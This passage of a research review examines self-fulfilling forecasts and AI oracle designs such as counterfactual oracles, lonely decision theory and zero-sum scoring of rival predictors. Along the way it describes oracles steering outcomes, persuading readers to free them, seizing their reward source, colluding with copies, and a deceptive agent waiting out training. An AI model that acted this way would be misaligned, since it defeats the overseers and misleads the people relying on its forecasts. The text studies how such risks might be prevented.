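Small gradient steps sometimes settle where complete refitting doesn't, as in the traffic example, where a learner that moves a little at a time goes to 0.5. Neural networks need separate treatment because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore assumes that the data react to the network's predictions instead of its parameters, and uses repeated retraining to look for a stable classifier.

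Above ρ = 1 the general guarantee disappears. A stable value for a single probability is still easy to find by repeatedly halving the range in which f must cross the diagonal. But Anagnostides and colleagues proved that with many linked quantities, finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone). Nobody knows a fast general method for that problem. The result holds for ρ just above 1, even with a squared loss and linear reactions. They also proved that any method that learns only by refitting needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. A predictor whose many forecasts affect one another may therefore never settle, and until it does, each forecast is wrong by the amount the next refit will move it.

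### Honest answers that nobody chose

If a predictor trained this way settles on a forecast, the forecast matches the probability of the outcome once the forecast is made, but that outcome can still be terrible. With the first S-shaped bank, two copies of a predictor that start training at 0.49 and 0.51 will end at 0.1 and 0.9, and nine in ten banks will fail under the second. The expected loss is 0.09 in both cases, so neither copy gained an advantage over the other by ending where it did.

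Sometimes the only fixed point is a bad one. For the bank with f(p) = 0.009 + 0.99p, ordinary training moves the forecast toward 0.9 from any starting point, although no update rewards the predictor for the bank's failure.

Vanessa Kosoy, also in reply to Maxwell, gave an example of a predictor that doesn't account for the effect of its predictions. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that B has a constant probability, estimates it from the record, and predicts A or B at random in those proportions. If it predicts B with frequency s, then B happens with frequency s + 0.01(1 − s), which is slightly more than s. Its estimate gradually rises until it always predicts B and B always happens, because predictions of B come true one percentage point more often than predictions of A.

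Treutlein and Hudson still consider such a predictor safer than one that optimises its score, including through its influence on the outcome. Its predictions match its beliefs, so people have better information, and they can try to use it only where there is a single, harmless fixed point. Where there are several, which one it reaches depends on starting conditions and details of the procedure, not on a goal, which is an advantage if most fixed points are tolerable. Treutlein and Hudson would prefer predictors that forecast only what they cannot influence.

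In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), the same two researchers conjecture that fixed points will tend to look good to the people who read the forecasts. People who hear that their plan will end badly usually drop it, so the forecast doesn't come true. The researchers acknowledge an exception where each person gains by acting on the bad news, as when investors sell because they expect prices to fall. Depositors in a bank run are in the same position.

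### What past data leave open

Hudson and Treutlein also give the main reply to the reassuring position. Data from before a model existed contain no case in which its prediction affected the outcome, so training on them can neither reward nor penalise the model for considering its influence. Many rules fit the data equally well, and the data don't determine which one the model learns.

Suppose developers train a predictor on thousands of banks with a weakness of 0.1, none of whose depositors saw a forecast. Then they release it, and depositors start to read. The predictor might have learned any of these rules:

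| Learned rule | Report in training | Report after release | Real probability after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report how often such banks fail when nobody sees a forecast | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Report a figure that is right once published | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Report the figure with the lowest expected loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

In training, the three rules give the same reports and the same loss. Continued training on live outcomes with the ordinary gradient would move the first and third towards 0.2, but if developers freeze the model at release, it will keep whichever rule it learned.

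Training that favours simple models gives some reason to expect honest reporting. An honest predictor works out the probability and reports it, while a score-maximising one must also calculate which report would score best, and in training this extra calculation never changes the answer. Hudson and Treutlein add that honest reporting, unlike score-maximising, does not favour one fixed point over another, so an honest predictor needs some other way to choose between them.

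Hubinger had also argued from simplicity, but reached a less comfortable conclusion. The two arguments are compatible, since a model could recognise itself in the world and still report its beliefs honestly. However, both are guesses about what is simple for a large network, and the reassuring position now depends on them.

Past data also don't show whether a predictor has learned to maximise its expected score at the time it answers or its score at the time the outcome arrives. A predictor that had learned the second rule would use any later opportunity to make its earlier forecast come true. Past data don't establish myopia either. A predictor might instead have learned to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer, which would give it a reason to attract a rapid stream of easy ones. If it had learned to minimise its total error, it would do best to discourage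 people from asking anything more.

A commenter objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the two researchers replied that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushed towards myopia and nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it.

### Consequence-blindness and lonely decisions

Past data leave the question open, so developers want another way to get a predictor that doesn't steer. Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor consequence-blind if it takes no account of how its own predictions affect what it predicts. Such a predictor treats the rest of the world as constant, so it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

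A forecast can influence the outcome in more than one way, and a predictor has to ignore them all. It most obviously does so through readers, such as the bank's depositors, but it can also do so through other predictors. Suppose two companies publish forecasts for the same bank. If each predictor ignores its own effect but treats the other's forecast as a fact about the world, the two will keep adjusting to each other until they reach a fixed point.

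The third route needs no cause and effect. Suppose people ask a predictor each day from Monday to Thursday whether the bank will fail by Friday. Monday's forecast alone may move few depositors. But if the predictor reasons that it will think the same way each day, it can treat Monday's choice as settling all four forecasts, which together may move many. Hudson and Treutlein call this acausal influence, and it can undo the benefits of myopia. A predictor that cares only about one question could still give an answer that is worse on its own, if its other answers would then follow the same policy and help it.

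Decision theory can specify precisely what a predictor should ignore. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent chooses by what each action would cause and holds everything else fixed. A predictor that followed it would ignore the mere correlation between itself and its copies. It would still take depositors into account, because publishing a forecast causes withdrawals, and it would report 0 for the original bank.

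*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a "lonely" version of causal decision theory. An LCDT agent uses a causal diagram that marks some points as agents' decisions. When choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to any other decision, including its own future ones. It then assumes that those decisions respond to a prior, a fixed estimate of how it is likely to act, instead of to its actual choice. It makes these cuts only when deciding, so it can otherwise keep an accurate model of how its actions affect people. Hudson and Treutlein equate consequence-blindness in a predictor with this theory, because a forecast can affect the world only through someone who acts on it.

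In the bank example, a predictor using lonely reasoning assumes that its actual forecast doesn't affect depositors. If its prior is that it will publish m, it expects them to respond to m and reports 0.1 + 0.5m. It gains nothing by shading the figure, so it has no motive to steer. But its report is accurate only if m is 0.2. If m is 0, it reports 0.1, and 15% of such banks fail. If it resets m to its last report each time, its reports go through the familiar corrections and converge to 0.2. With an S-shaped reaction function, the same procedure leads to the low or the high fixed point, depending on the initial prior m.

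The theory was designed mainly to prevent deception, and *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* shows how with a puzzle. An agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or already released. Misbehaving earns 1 point in training and ends the run, but earns 4 points after release. A causal agent may wait and behave well in case it is in training. A lonely agent thinks it cannot affect the overseer, so it sees no benefit in waiting and misbehaves at once, which lets the developers catch it in training.

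Loneliness would make a general-purpose agent less useful. It would have no reason to ask a person to open a door, since it would expect the request to have no effect. If its reward depended on a person's approval, it would be indifferent between all its options. Neither problem matters much for a predictor, whose developers can compute its score from recorded outcomes.

The need to mark agents in the diagram is a more serious problem. If the predictor models depositors as flows of money instead of as people making decisions, it has no links to cut and will steer as before. The theory also doesn't rule out long-term plans that bypass agents. An LCDT agent might start building a factory because, under its prior, its later self will probably carry on. LCDT also describes how a system should decide without giving a method for training one to decide that way. Hudson and Treutlein concluded in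 2023 that a predictor that ignores both its causal and its acausal influence would be ideal for safety, that it was unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knew how to make training more likely to produce one.

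## The case for scoring only answers that nobody reads

A forecast can influence depositors only if somebody reads it. Developers who can't train a predictor to ignore its influence might instead score it only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed such a design, the counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) and revised it in 2018.

The argument starts from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and escaping would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Its developers could switch it off before anyone reads the answer, but it would then have no reason to answer well.

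### How erasure works

The counterfactual oracle avoids this by keeping the reading and the scoring apart.

1. Someone asks the oracle a question, such as how likely the bank is to fail this year, and the oracle stores its answer out of sight.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, selects a small share of answers for erasure, say 1%.
3. If the draw selects this answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits to see what happens to the bank, compares the outcome with the stored answer, and gives the oracle its score.
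4. If the draw passes the answer over, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the developers switch it off. Only then do people read the answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and S a proper scoring rule on which higher scores are better. Let I be 1 if an erasure (E) occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

and its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

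The oracle can't change P(E), so it can raise its expected score only by giving an answer that scores better when erasure occurs. Nobody reads the answer o in that case, so o can't affect the outcome F. Proper scoring rules require this, and the best answer is therefore E[F | E], the honest forecast for a world in which the answer goes unread.

The reward for answers that are read could be any constant instead of zero, as long as the oracle can't influence the draw. If it could, the constant would matter. For example, if the score is the negative of the Brier loss, every erased answer earns zero or less, so the oracle would gain by avoiding erasure.

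For the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the counterfactual oracle answers 0.1. If the developers publish that, the bank fails with probability 0.15. The published forecast is therefore too low, but the oracle did not adjust it to improve its score.

The design helps most when the self-confirming answer is terrible. For the bank with f(p) = 0.009 + 0.99p, the only correct public forecast is 0.9. The counterfactual oracle predicts 0.009, and publishing this raises the probability of failure only to about 0.018. Armstrong's perverse donor replaces a £1,000,000 cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The oracle would predict £1,000,000, so the donor would give £999,999.

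Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the method on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. With one, a company earned 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the forecast was 6. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts were still wrong, because publishing them raised each company's profit to 30% above the forecast. A network this simple could not have manipulated anyone, so the experiment illustrates what a predictor learns from erased forecasts but does not test whether erasure would keep a capable system from manipulating people.

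Researchers at DeepMind expressed the same reasoning in diagrams of causes and effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) applies this result to the counterfactual oracle, using a diagram that shows both the world where people read the oracle's answer and the world where nobody does. Only the second world has an arrow to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

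### Why the oracle must also be myopic

The proof covers one question at a time. People read 99% of the answers, and those answers can change which questions the oracle gets later, so an oracle that optimized for later scores could still steer.

Suppose the oracle forecasts each morning whether the bank will fail that day, and minimises its total loss on erased forecasts over the month. It then has an incentive to overstate the risk. If it honestly answers 0.1, its loss on each erased forecast is 0.09, and the bank lasts about 6.7 days. If it answers about 0.22, its loss on each erased forecast rises to about 0.105, but depositors who read the other forecasts become alarmed, and the bank lasts only 4.7 days. Fewer forecasts are then erased, so the oracle's expected total loss falls by about a sixth.

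Erasure removes the oracle's incentive to influence the present outcome, but myopia is needed to remove its incentive to influence later ones. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each question to be its own episode, which must end before anyone reads the answer. The oracle must optimize only its score for that question.

Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, also needs single episodes. People read all of its answers, but it must choose from a short list that its developers consider safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". A short list makes it hard for the oracle to persuade somebody to open the box, but gives much less protection against self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list for the bank with the S-shaped reaction function contains only 0.1 and 0.9, both answers have the same Brier loss, and one of them will probably cause the bank to close. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend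 this oracle for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, and consider it worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes that outcome likely.

### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

The counterfactual oracle does not need a reward function, as Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, a reply to a question from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In this version, the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Each erasure adds a special symbol to the record, and the oracle always predicts as if that symbol had just appeared. Later authors tried the same assumption as a prompt for language models. Developers can also compare the oracle's predictions with and without the symbol to estimate how far a forecast would move the outcome. For the original bank,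 the prediction is 0.1 with the symbol and 0.2 without it.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the whole design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The training examples are randomly selected questions whose answers are erased before anyone reads them. The label for each is whatever then happens in the world, with no influence from the answer. The oracle keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt as the world changes.

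Dai took the last point from Christiano, whose version appears in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The draw takes place after the system has answered, so if the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave one way on training questions and another on the rest.

This partly closes the gap left by past data, which three rules fitted equally well. On a live question about the original bank, those rules give 0.1 (the unread failure rate), 0.2 (the figure that is right once published) and 0 (the figure with the lowest expected loss once published). If the answer is erased unread, the bank fails with probability 0.1 whichever rule is used. The first rule then has an expected loss of 0.09 and the other two have 0.10, so training now slightly favours the first.

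But random selection doesn't guarantee myopia. A commenter on Dai's post, Ofer, imagined a learning method that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and scrambles its parameters when it fails. Models that also make their own success in future episodes more likely will last longest, even though the method evaluates only the current one. Dai thought gradient descent would not have this effect, because each update moves away from parameters that raise the current loss. Evan Hubinger still found it quite plausible that training would produce a non-myopic model, because such models may be easier to find.

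### What to ask

The oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them, so their usefulness depends on the question. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI*, offered prizes for questions that were both safe and useful, and warned that an answer might be "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

Dai entered a question whose answer is useful even though it describes a world where nobody reads it. The oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, during some future period. After an erasure, people write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the predicted posts resemble the highest-rated ones. Any good argument in the oracle's answer is just as good for people who read it today, even though reading it will change what they write next.

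Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, gave Dai the prize for counterfactual oracles and judged that the best entries asked what people would have achieved had they done some difficult work. If people would have to commission that work, they need to do so only after an answer is erased. When the answer isn't erased, they read a prediction of the result straight away.

Scoring only unread answers also suits warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. Dai proposed asking about future crimes for this reason, but noticed that an oracle would never receive a score for predicting a crime or disaster that would destroy it or its scoring system. The oracle might therefore leave out the worst events and give people a false sense of security.

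Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer is less useful in another of Dai's entries, on preparing a candidate for a debate. The oracle predicts a transcript, which the candidate studies. The candidate will then say different things and the opponent will reply differently, so the transcript will no longer match the debate. Dai proposed asking again after each round of preparation until the candidate wins consistently or an erasure occurs. Each new transcript reflects the candidate's study of the earlier ones, but not of the new one. If developers published each answer about the bank before asking again, the oracle would make the familiar corrections towards 0.2.

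Other questions need a commitment about what will happen after an erasure. A funder can't just ask which of a million projects to support, because nobody will fund the project the oracle names if nobody reads its answer. Armstrong proposes that the funder promise to pick two teams at random after an erasure, support both for a year and compare them. The oracle can then name the team it expects to beat the others most consistently. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is also useful only if somebody will test the treatment when the answer is erased.

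### Scarce scores and a grader to attack

Rare erasures leave an oracle little to learn from. If developers erase 1% of answers, they need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Erasing half would speed up learning but deprive people of half the answers. Developers can reduce the problem by training the oracle on past data first and using erasures only to correct it as conditions change. Dai cautioned that the oracle might still perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while it adjusted.

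*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to choose its answer. People then never lose an answer, but the developers have to specify within that model what it would mean for nobody to read one. Real erasures don't require this modelling, because they actually prevent people from reading the answer.

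In the discussion of the contest, Christiano doubted that erasures were needed. Developers normally collect data while their models are in use, then look for the parameters that would have predicted those data best. He agreed that this leads to a fixed point but asked why that would be bad, since the procedure doesn't search for answers that work against people. One reply is the example of the bank with the fixed point at 0.9, although few real forecasts are likely to have such a strong effect.

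A capable system might also attack the scoring process. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) argue in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that the best strategy for a system maximising its reward, if it is able, is to take over whatever supplies the reward and neutralise anyone who could interfere. The counterfactual oracle's reward comes from an automated grader, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle can't manipulate.

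Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to this assumption in the comments on Dai's post. He argued that the grader is a physical machine, so the design still runs a system that would gain by interfering with it. Dai replied that a simple program comparing a stored number with a separately recorded outcome leaves little to attack. Christiano added that gradient descent doesn't optimise for such attacks, and that any danger would come from a model that had acquired aims of its own.

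Dai then found a harder version of the problem. Even a model that cared about the true distance between its answer and the outcome, rather than the grader's score, could reduce that distance by breaking out and changing the outcome. The developers therefore still need a consequence-blind predictor, which erasure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cohen and colleagues protect the reward by controlling when it is given. Their system works in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it all its rewards before opening the door. Opening the door ends the episode, so the system gains nothing from any effect it has on the outside world. They prove their results for an idealised algorithm that they admit no computer could run. The arrangement also suits answers that an operator can judge on the spot, such as an argument or a research proposal, but not a forecast of a bank failure, which has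 to be scored against events outside the room.

### Oracles that affect one another

The proof also assumes that no oracle influences the outcome after an erasure. This fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. Suppose people keep asking until they get an answer they can read, and every oracle gives the same answer m. Even if one oracle's answer is erased, depositors will soon read m from another, and the bank will fail with probability 0.1 + 0.5m. The best answer is therefore 0.2, just as if there were no erasures. If the reaction function has several fixed points, the problem of choosing between them also returns.

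Rival oracles cause the same problem even when everyone follows the rule. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that if several groups run their own counterfactual oracles with separate random draws, each oracle learns from outcomes that the others' published answers have influenced. The groups could avoid this by sharing one draw, so that all their answers are withheld at the same time, but they would have to agree to do so.

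Oracles might also cooperate. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, two low-bandwidth oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer. Every five-bit message may be harmless by itself, but two combined could get both oracles released. The oracles can't do this if people can check and score the first half before asking for the second.

Oracles may not need to communicate, because of the acausal influence that Hudson and Treutlein described. If a counterfactual oracle writes a message that would persuade its readers to free it, other oracles that reason the same way have probably written one too, and an oracle that has already been freed might release it before its developers switch it off. An oracle that follows causal decision theory and cares only about its present score would ignore this possibility, but training doesn't ensure that an oracle will be like this.

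Hubinger's own contest entry had a related problem. In his scheme, when the oracle's answer is erased, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the developers score the oracle on how well it predicted that person's answer. Dai asked whether the oracle might slant its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's main answer easier to predict. Scoring the oracle only when all the smaller answers are erased too would prevent this, but then people would have to do the entire task by hand.

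Hubinger next suggested subtracting from each answer's loss the average loss on the other answers to parts of the same task. The losses would then add up to zero, so the oracle's separate runs could not all gain by cooperating. But he also noticed that the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so it doesn't affect the gradient and training would not change.

The contestant cousin_it won $150 for identifying a problem with oracles whose prediction periods overlap. His own entry asked an oracle to predict the most useful message that people would send back to themselves after a week without seeing its answer. If a hostile AI took control during that week, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would pass it on to people in the present. With overlapping oracles, a message could travel back from one oracle to the next across decades.

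A partial remedy from the discussion is for people to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an answer erased, with insurance to cover the cost. This breaks the chain, but a message can still make a single jump. The hostile AI would also have to be willing to spend effort in its own world for the sake of a world where the erasure never happened. Short answers reduce the danger further because they leave less room for a harmful message.

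### The reader's own world

Heitzig objects to the question that a counterfactual oracle is asked. The oracle answers on the assumption that nobody will learn its answer, which is false for anyone who reads it, as the reader knew when asking. Heitzig concludes that the oracle describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what readers believe.

The objection matters little for Dai's forum posts, or for warnings that people intend to prove false. It does hold for the bank, where the size of the error depends on how strongly depositors react. If f(p) = a + bp, the oracle answers a, and that forecast is wrong by ab once published. The error is 0.05 for the original bank, half that of the forecast that maximises the expected Brier score. It would be 0.002 if depositors reacted a twenty-fifth as strongly.

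A reader who knows the reaction function can work out how to correct the oracle's answer, but anyone who wants to publish a corrected figure must again look for a fixed point, a figure that stays accurate after people react to it. If there are several, someone must choose between them, so the counterfactual oracle has only moved that choice from the machine to a person. Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and to have the oracle report a set of values chosen by a fixed rule.

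## The case for changing the score or the form of the answer

Scoring only unread answers gives people a forecast for a world in which nobody read it. Two other proposals let people read the forecast and act on it. The first makes predictors compete, so that none gains when the outcome is easy to predict. The second lets a predictor answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

### A forecast for each decision

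A forecast affects the outcome through what people do after reading it. Someone with a decision to make can therefore ask for a separate forecast for each option. Each forecast assumes that its option is chosen, so it stays correct whichever option the reader picks.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without extra care and 20% of the time with it. No single forecast is right, because anything above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and anything else leaves it at 90%. A predictor that minimises its expected loss will report exactly 70%, so the patient will get no extra care. Two conditional forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, are both correct and make the decision easy.

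Depositors make thousands of separate decisions, but a bank regulator can treat the announcement itself as the decision. The regulator asks privately how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. For the first S-shaped bank, all three forecasts are fixed points, so the correct answers are also 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The regulator will publish 0.1, and a person will have chosen among the fixed points knowing what each would lead to.

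Scoring can reward a dishonest forecast when only the chosen option is tested. Suppose a funder can support project A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or project B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. An expert, human or machine, forecasts both, and the funder supports the one with the higher forecast. The funder can score only that forecast, because the other project never runs. If the expert is honest, the funder supports A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25 because A is as likely to fail as to succeed. If the expert calls A hopeless but is honest about B, the funder supports B, so the expected loss is only 0.09 and the lie about A is never discovered.

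In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a funder always takes the option with the best forecast, any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike will sometimes reward a lone expert for lying. A rule that rewarded some outcomes more than others might avoid this, but its designer would have to put a value on every outcome.

The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, earn points for improving on the previous forecast, and get nothing for options that nobody takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is 1/3. If the trader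 corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, where the trader has improved nothing and earns nothing. If the trader also reports that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being taken. The funder might choose A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, then divide the expert's loss by the probability of the option chosen. A loss on B is then multiplied by 100, which makes up for how rarely B is chosen. An honest expert's expected loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 whatever the probabilities of A and B, so the expert gains nothing by swaying the decision. Chen and colleagues compare the funder to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students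 will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones carry more weight.

The drawback is that the funder must sometimes support the worse project. In the first version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) doubts that people could commit to this when one option is terrible. Making the chance of choosing that option tiny creates a different problem, because a predictor can learn almost nothing about an option that is chosen once in a million decisions.

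Chen and colleagues also considered asking the expert only for a recommendation and paying according to the result. This needs no randomness if the funder wants to maximise expected value, but it reveals little. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), which reviews this line of work, credits Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with showing in 2020 that the funder can get an honest figure only for the expected utility of the recommended option. Hudson adds that the funder must be able to say what each result is worth, and that some results might change the funder's values or ability to report them. Rewarding an AI system according to results also gives it a stake in them, which building a predictor was meant to avoid.

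### Scoring experts against each other

Hudson's remedy is to use two experts and subtract each one's score from the other's. If they forecast p₁ and p₂ for the chosen project, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first expert's net loss is

(p₁ − y)² − (p₂ − y)².

The second expert's net loss is the same number with the opposite sign, so the game is zero-sum. When the two disagree about a project, the funder believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose both experts know the true probabilities and both report 0.1 for B.

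| Reports for A | Project funded | Expert 1's expected net loss | Expert 2's expected net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 1 says 0, expert 2 says 0.5 | A | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both say 0 | B | 0 | 0 |

Funding an easy project no longer benefits either expert, since it lowers the rival's loss by the same amount. An expert who lies alone about A doesn't change the decision and expects to lose to the rival by 0.25. If both lie, the funder chooses B, but either expert could then gain 0.25 by telling the truth about A. An expert who exaggerates by claiming that B will succeed with probability 0.9 gets B funded, but expects to lose to an honest rival by 0.64.

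Hudson proves a general version for any finite number of options and outcomes and for two or more experts. Each expert receives their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Hudson assumes that the funder can rank any two outcome distributions consistently, and that every expert knows the true probabilities and reports whatever earns the best expected score given the others' reports. Honest reporting by everyone is then a Nash equilibrium. In every equilibrium the funder takes the best option, and all the experts forecast it correctly.

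Experts have no incentive to lie about the rejected options, but only a weak incentive to be right about them. If both experts say that B has no chance, one could try to profit by raising its forecast for B to just over 0.5, so that the funder picks B and the other expert's error is exposed. Under the Brier loss this fails, because a forecast of 0.5 for B is a worse error than a forecast of 0. Under the logarithmic rule it works once the false forecast is below about 0.001. A funder who wants reliable forecasts for several options can choose at random among the acceptable ones. The disastrous options can still have zero probability of being chosen, unlike in a market with one forecast at a time.

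Believing the more favourable forecast means ignoring half of the advice, which a funder may be reluctant to do. With two experts, averaging also works, provided the funder's preferences satisfy a standard condition called independence (mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which the funder prefers). With many experts, averaging can fail. If a dozen experts all falsely call project A hopeless, no single expert can raise A's average above B's, so none gains by telling the truth. Hudson shows that averaging works again if experts can act in groups, or if the funder occasionally leaves one of them out of the average at random.

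The options also have to be specific. A diner who asks about restaurants but not about dishes leaves the predictor some influence over which dish they order. Detailed options make a long list, but the diner can split it in half, ask how the meal would turn out if they chose from each half, and repeat with the better half. Narrowing a million options to one this way takes about 20 comparisons.

Hudson also proves that the subtraction is necessary, because any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum. Developers who want honest conditional forecasts from score-maximising predictors therefore need to design the incentive deliberately. Giving a prize to whichever expert did better won't work. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites work by Jens Witkowski and colleagues showing that winner-take-all contests push forecasters towards extreme forecasts.

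### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the method on simulated decisions with eight options, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually took the option with the best forecast. Hudson let the gradient run through the forecasts' effect on the decision, so training on the ordinary score would teach a model to steer the decision.

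One model trained on its own logarithmic score. A second trained against an exact copy of itself, and the gradient treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. A third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other.

The first model became the most accurate on the options the decision-maker chose, because it had steered the decision-maker towards predictable options. Its accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both competitive versions kept improving on all three measures, and they were statistically significantly better than the first model in overall accuracy and in the decision-maker's results. Changing to the Brier loss, averaging the forecasts or adding more competitors made no major difference.

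Hudson then took a model that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. Competition with an exact copy worked about as well as cutting the gradient through the decision. The dropout version worked faster and reduced the steering more.

The algebra explains why the exact copy did no better. Let R be the probability that the decision-maker takes an option, ℓ the model's loss on it and ℓ₀ the copy's loss. The option contributes R(ℓ − ℓ₀) to the objective, and a small change in the forecast alters this by

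R′(ℓ − ℓ₀) + Rℓ′.

The first term is the reward for moving the decision. It vanishes when the copy is exact, because ℓ and ℓ₀ are then equal. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes leaves out the same term, so competition adds little where developers already use a stop-gradient. Competition would matter most for a predictor that searches for the best-scoring answer when somebody asks a question. Hudson's small networks are weak evidence about how such a system would behave.

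### Collusion, copies and private knowledge

Two experts can't both gain by colluding, since their net scores always add up to zero. If everyone knows the true probabilities, a group can't gain by colluding against an honest expert either, because the honest expert's forecast is at least as good as any other. But two experts who collude don't expect to do worse than if both were honest. When both call project A hopeless, each still expects a net loss of zero. Two AI systems with an outside reason to prefer B could therefore agree on the lie, and their only incentive not to would be the 0.25 that either could gain by breaking the agreement.

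Using two copies of one model ensures that they know the same things, which the theorems require, but it may remove that temptation. A copy might reason that its twin will give the same answer it does, which is the acausal influence that Hudson and Treutlein warned about. It would then expect a net score of zero whatever it says, and would have no reason to be honest even about the project that the funder will choose. The theorems assume that each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. In the experiments the gradient did this, but nobody has a reliable way to make a planning system do the same.

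Knowledge that only one expert has is a more ordinary and probably more common problem. Suppose expert 1 knows the true probabilities, while expert 2 believes they are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. If expert 1 is honest, the funder supports A, and expert 1 beats its rival by 0.2² = 0.04. If expert 1 calls A hopeless, the highest remaining forecast for A is 0.3, so the funder supports B, and expert 1 wins by 0.3² = 0.09. Lying also helps expert 1 if the funder averages the forecasts. Like the trader in solar power, expert 1 gains by steering the decision towards the option its rival is most wrong about.

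Hudson's theorems don't cover this case. The dropout experiment is mildly reassuring, since the two forecasts differed there without leading to dishonesty, but both came from the same model. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) offers another partial answer. In its model, people with different information submit reports without seeing one another's. None can be sure which option the combined reports will favour, so every forecast has some chance of counting. Under certain technical conditions, honesty is then strictly best even though the decision rule involves no randomness. A capable AI system might predict its rivals' reports too well for this to work.

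Experts might pool their knowledge if they could see one another's forecasts and revise their own, but Chen and colleagues point out that an expert could mislead the others early on and profit later from a large correction. Alternatively, one expert could recommend a project and be paid by results, while another forecasts how the recommended project will turn out. This works even if the two know different things, but it gives the first expert a stake in the outcome.

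All these designs assume that experts influence the outcome only through the decision. An expert that could also act in the world might make its rival's forecast wrong, like the company head in Demski's story who bets against the company and then ruins it.

### What competition leaves undecided

Subtraction can also improve an ordinary public forecast. One expert publishes a forecast p for the bank, and a second expert sees it and submits a sealed forecast. The second expert's best report is f(p), with an expected loss of f(p)(1 − f(p)). This equals the penalty for unpredictability in the first expert's loss, so subtracting the second expert's loss from the first's leaves only the penalty for dishonesty. The first expert then does best by publishing a fixed point, so for the original bank it publishes 0.2 instead of 0.

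For the bank with stable fixed points at 0.30 and 0.95, both forecasts have a net loss of zero, so the score doesn't determine which one the expert publishes. The expert no longer gains by bringing about a near-certain failure, but the score doesn't discourage it from doing so either.

### Answers that are sets

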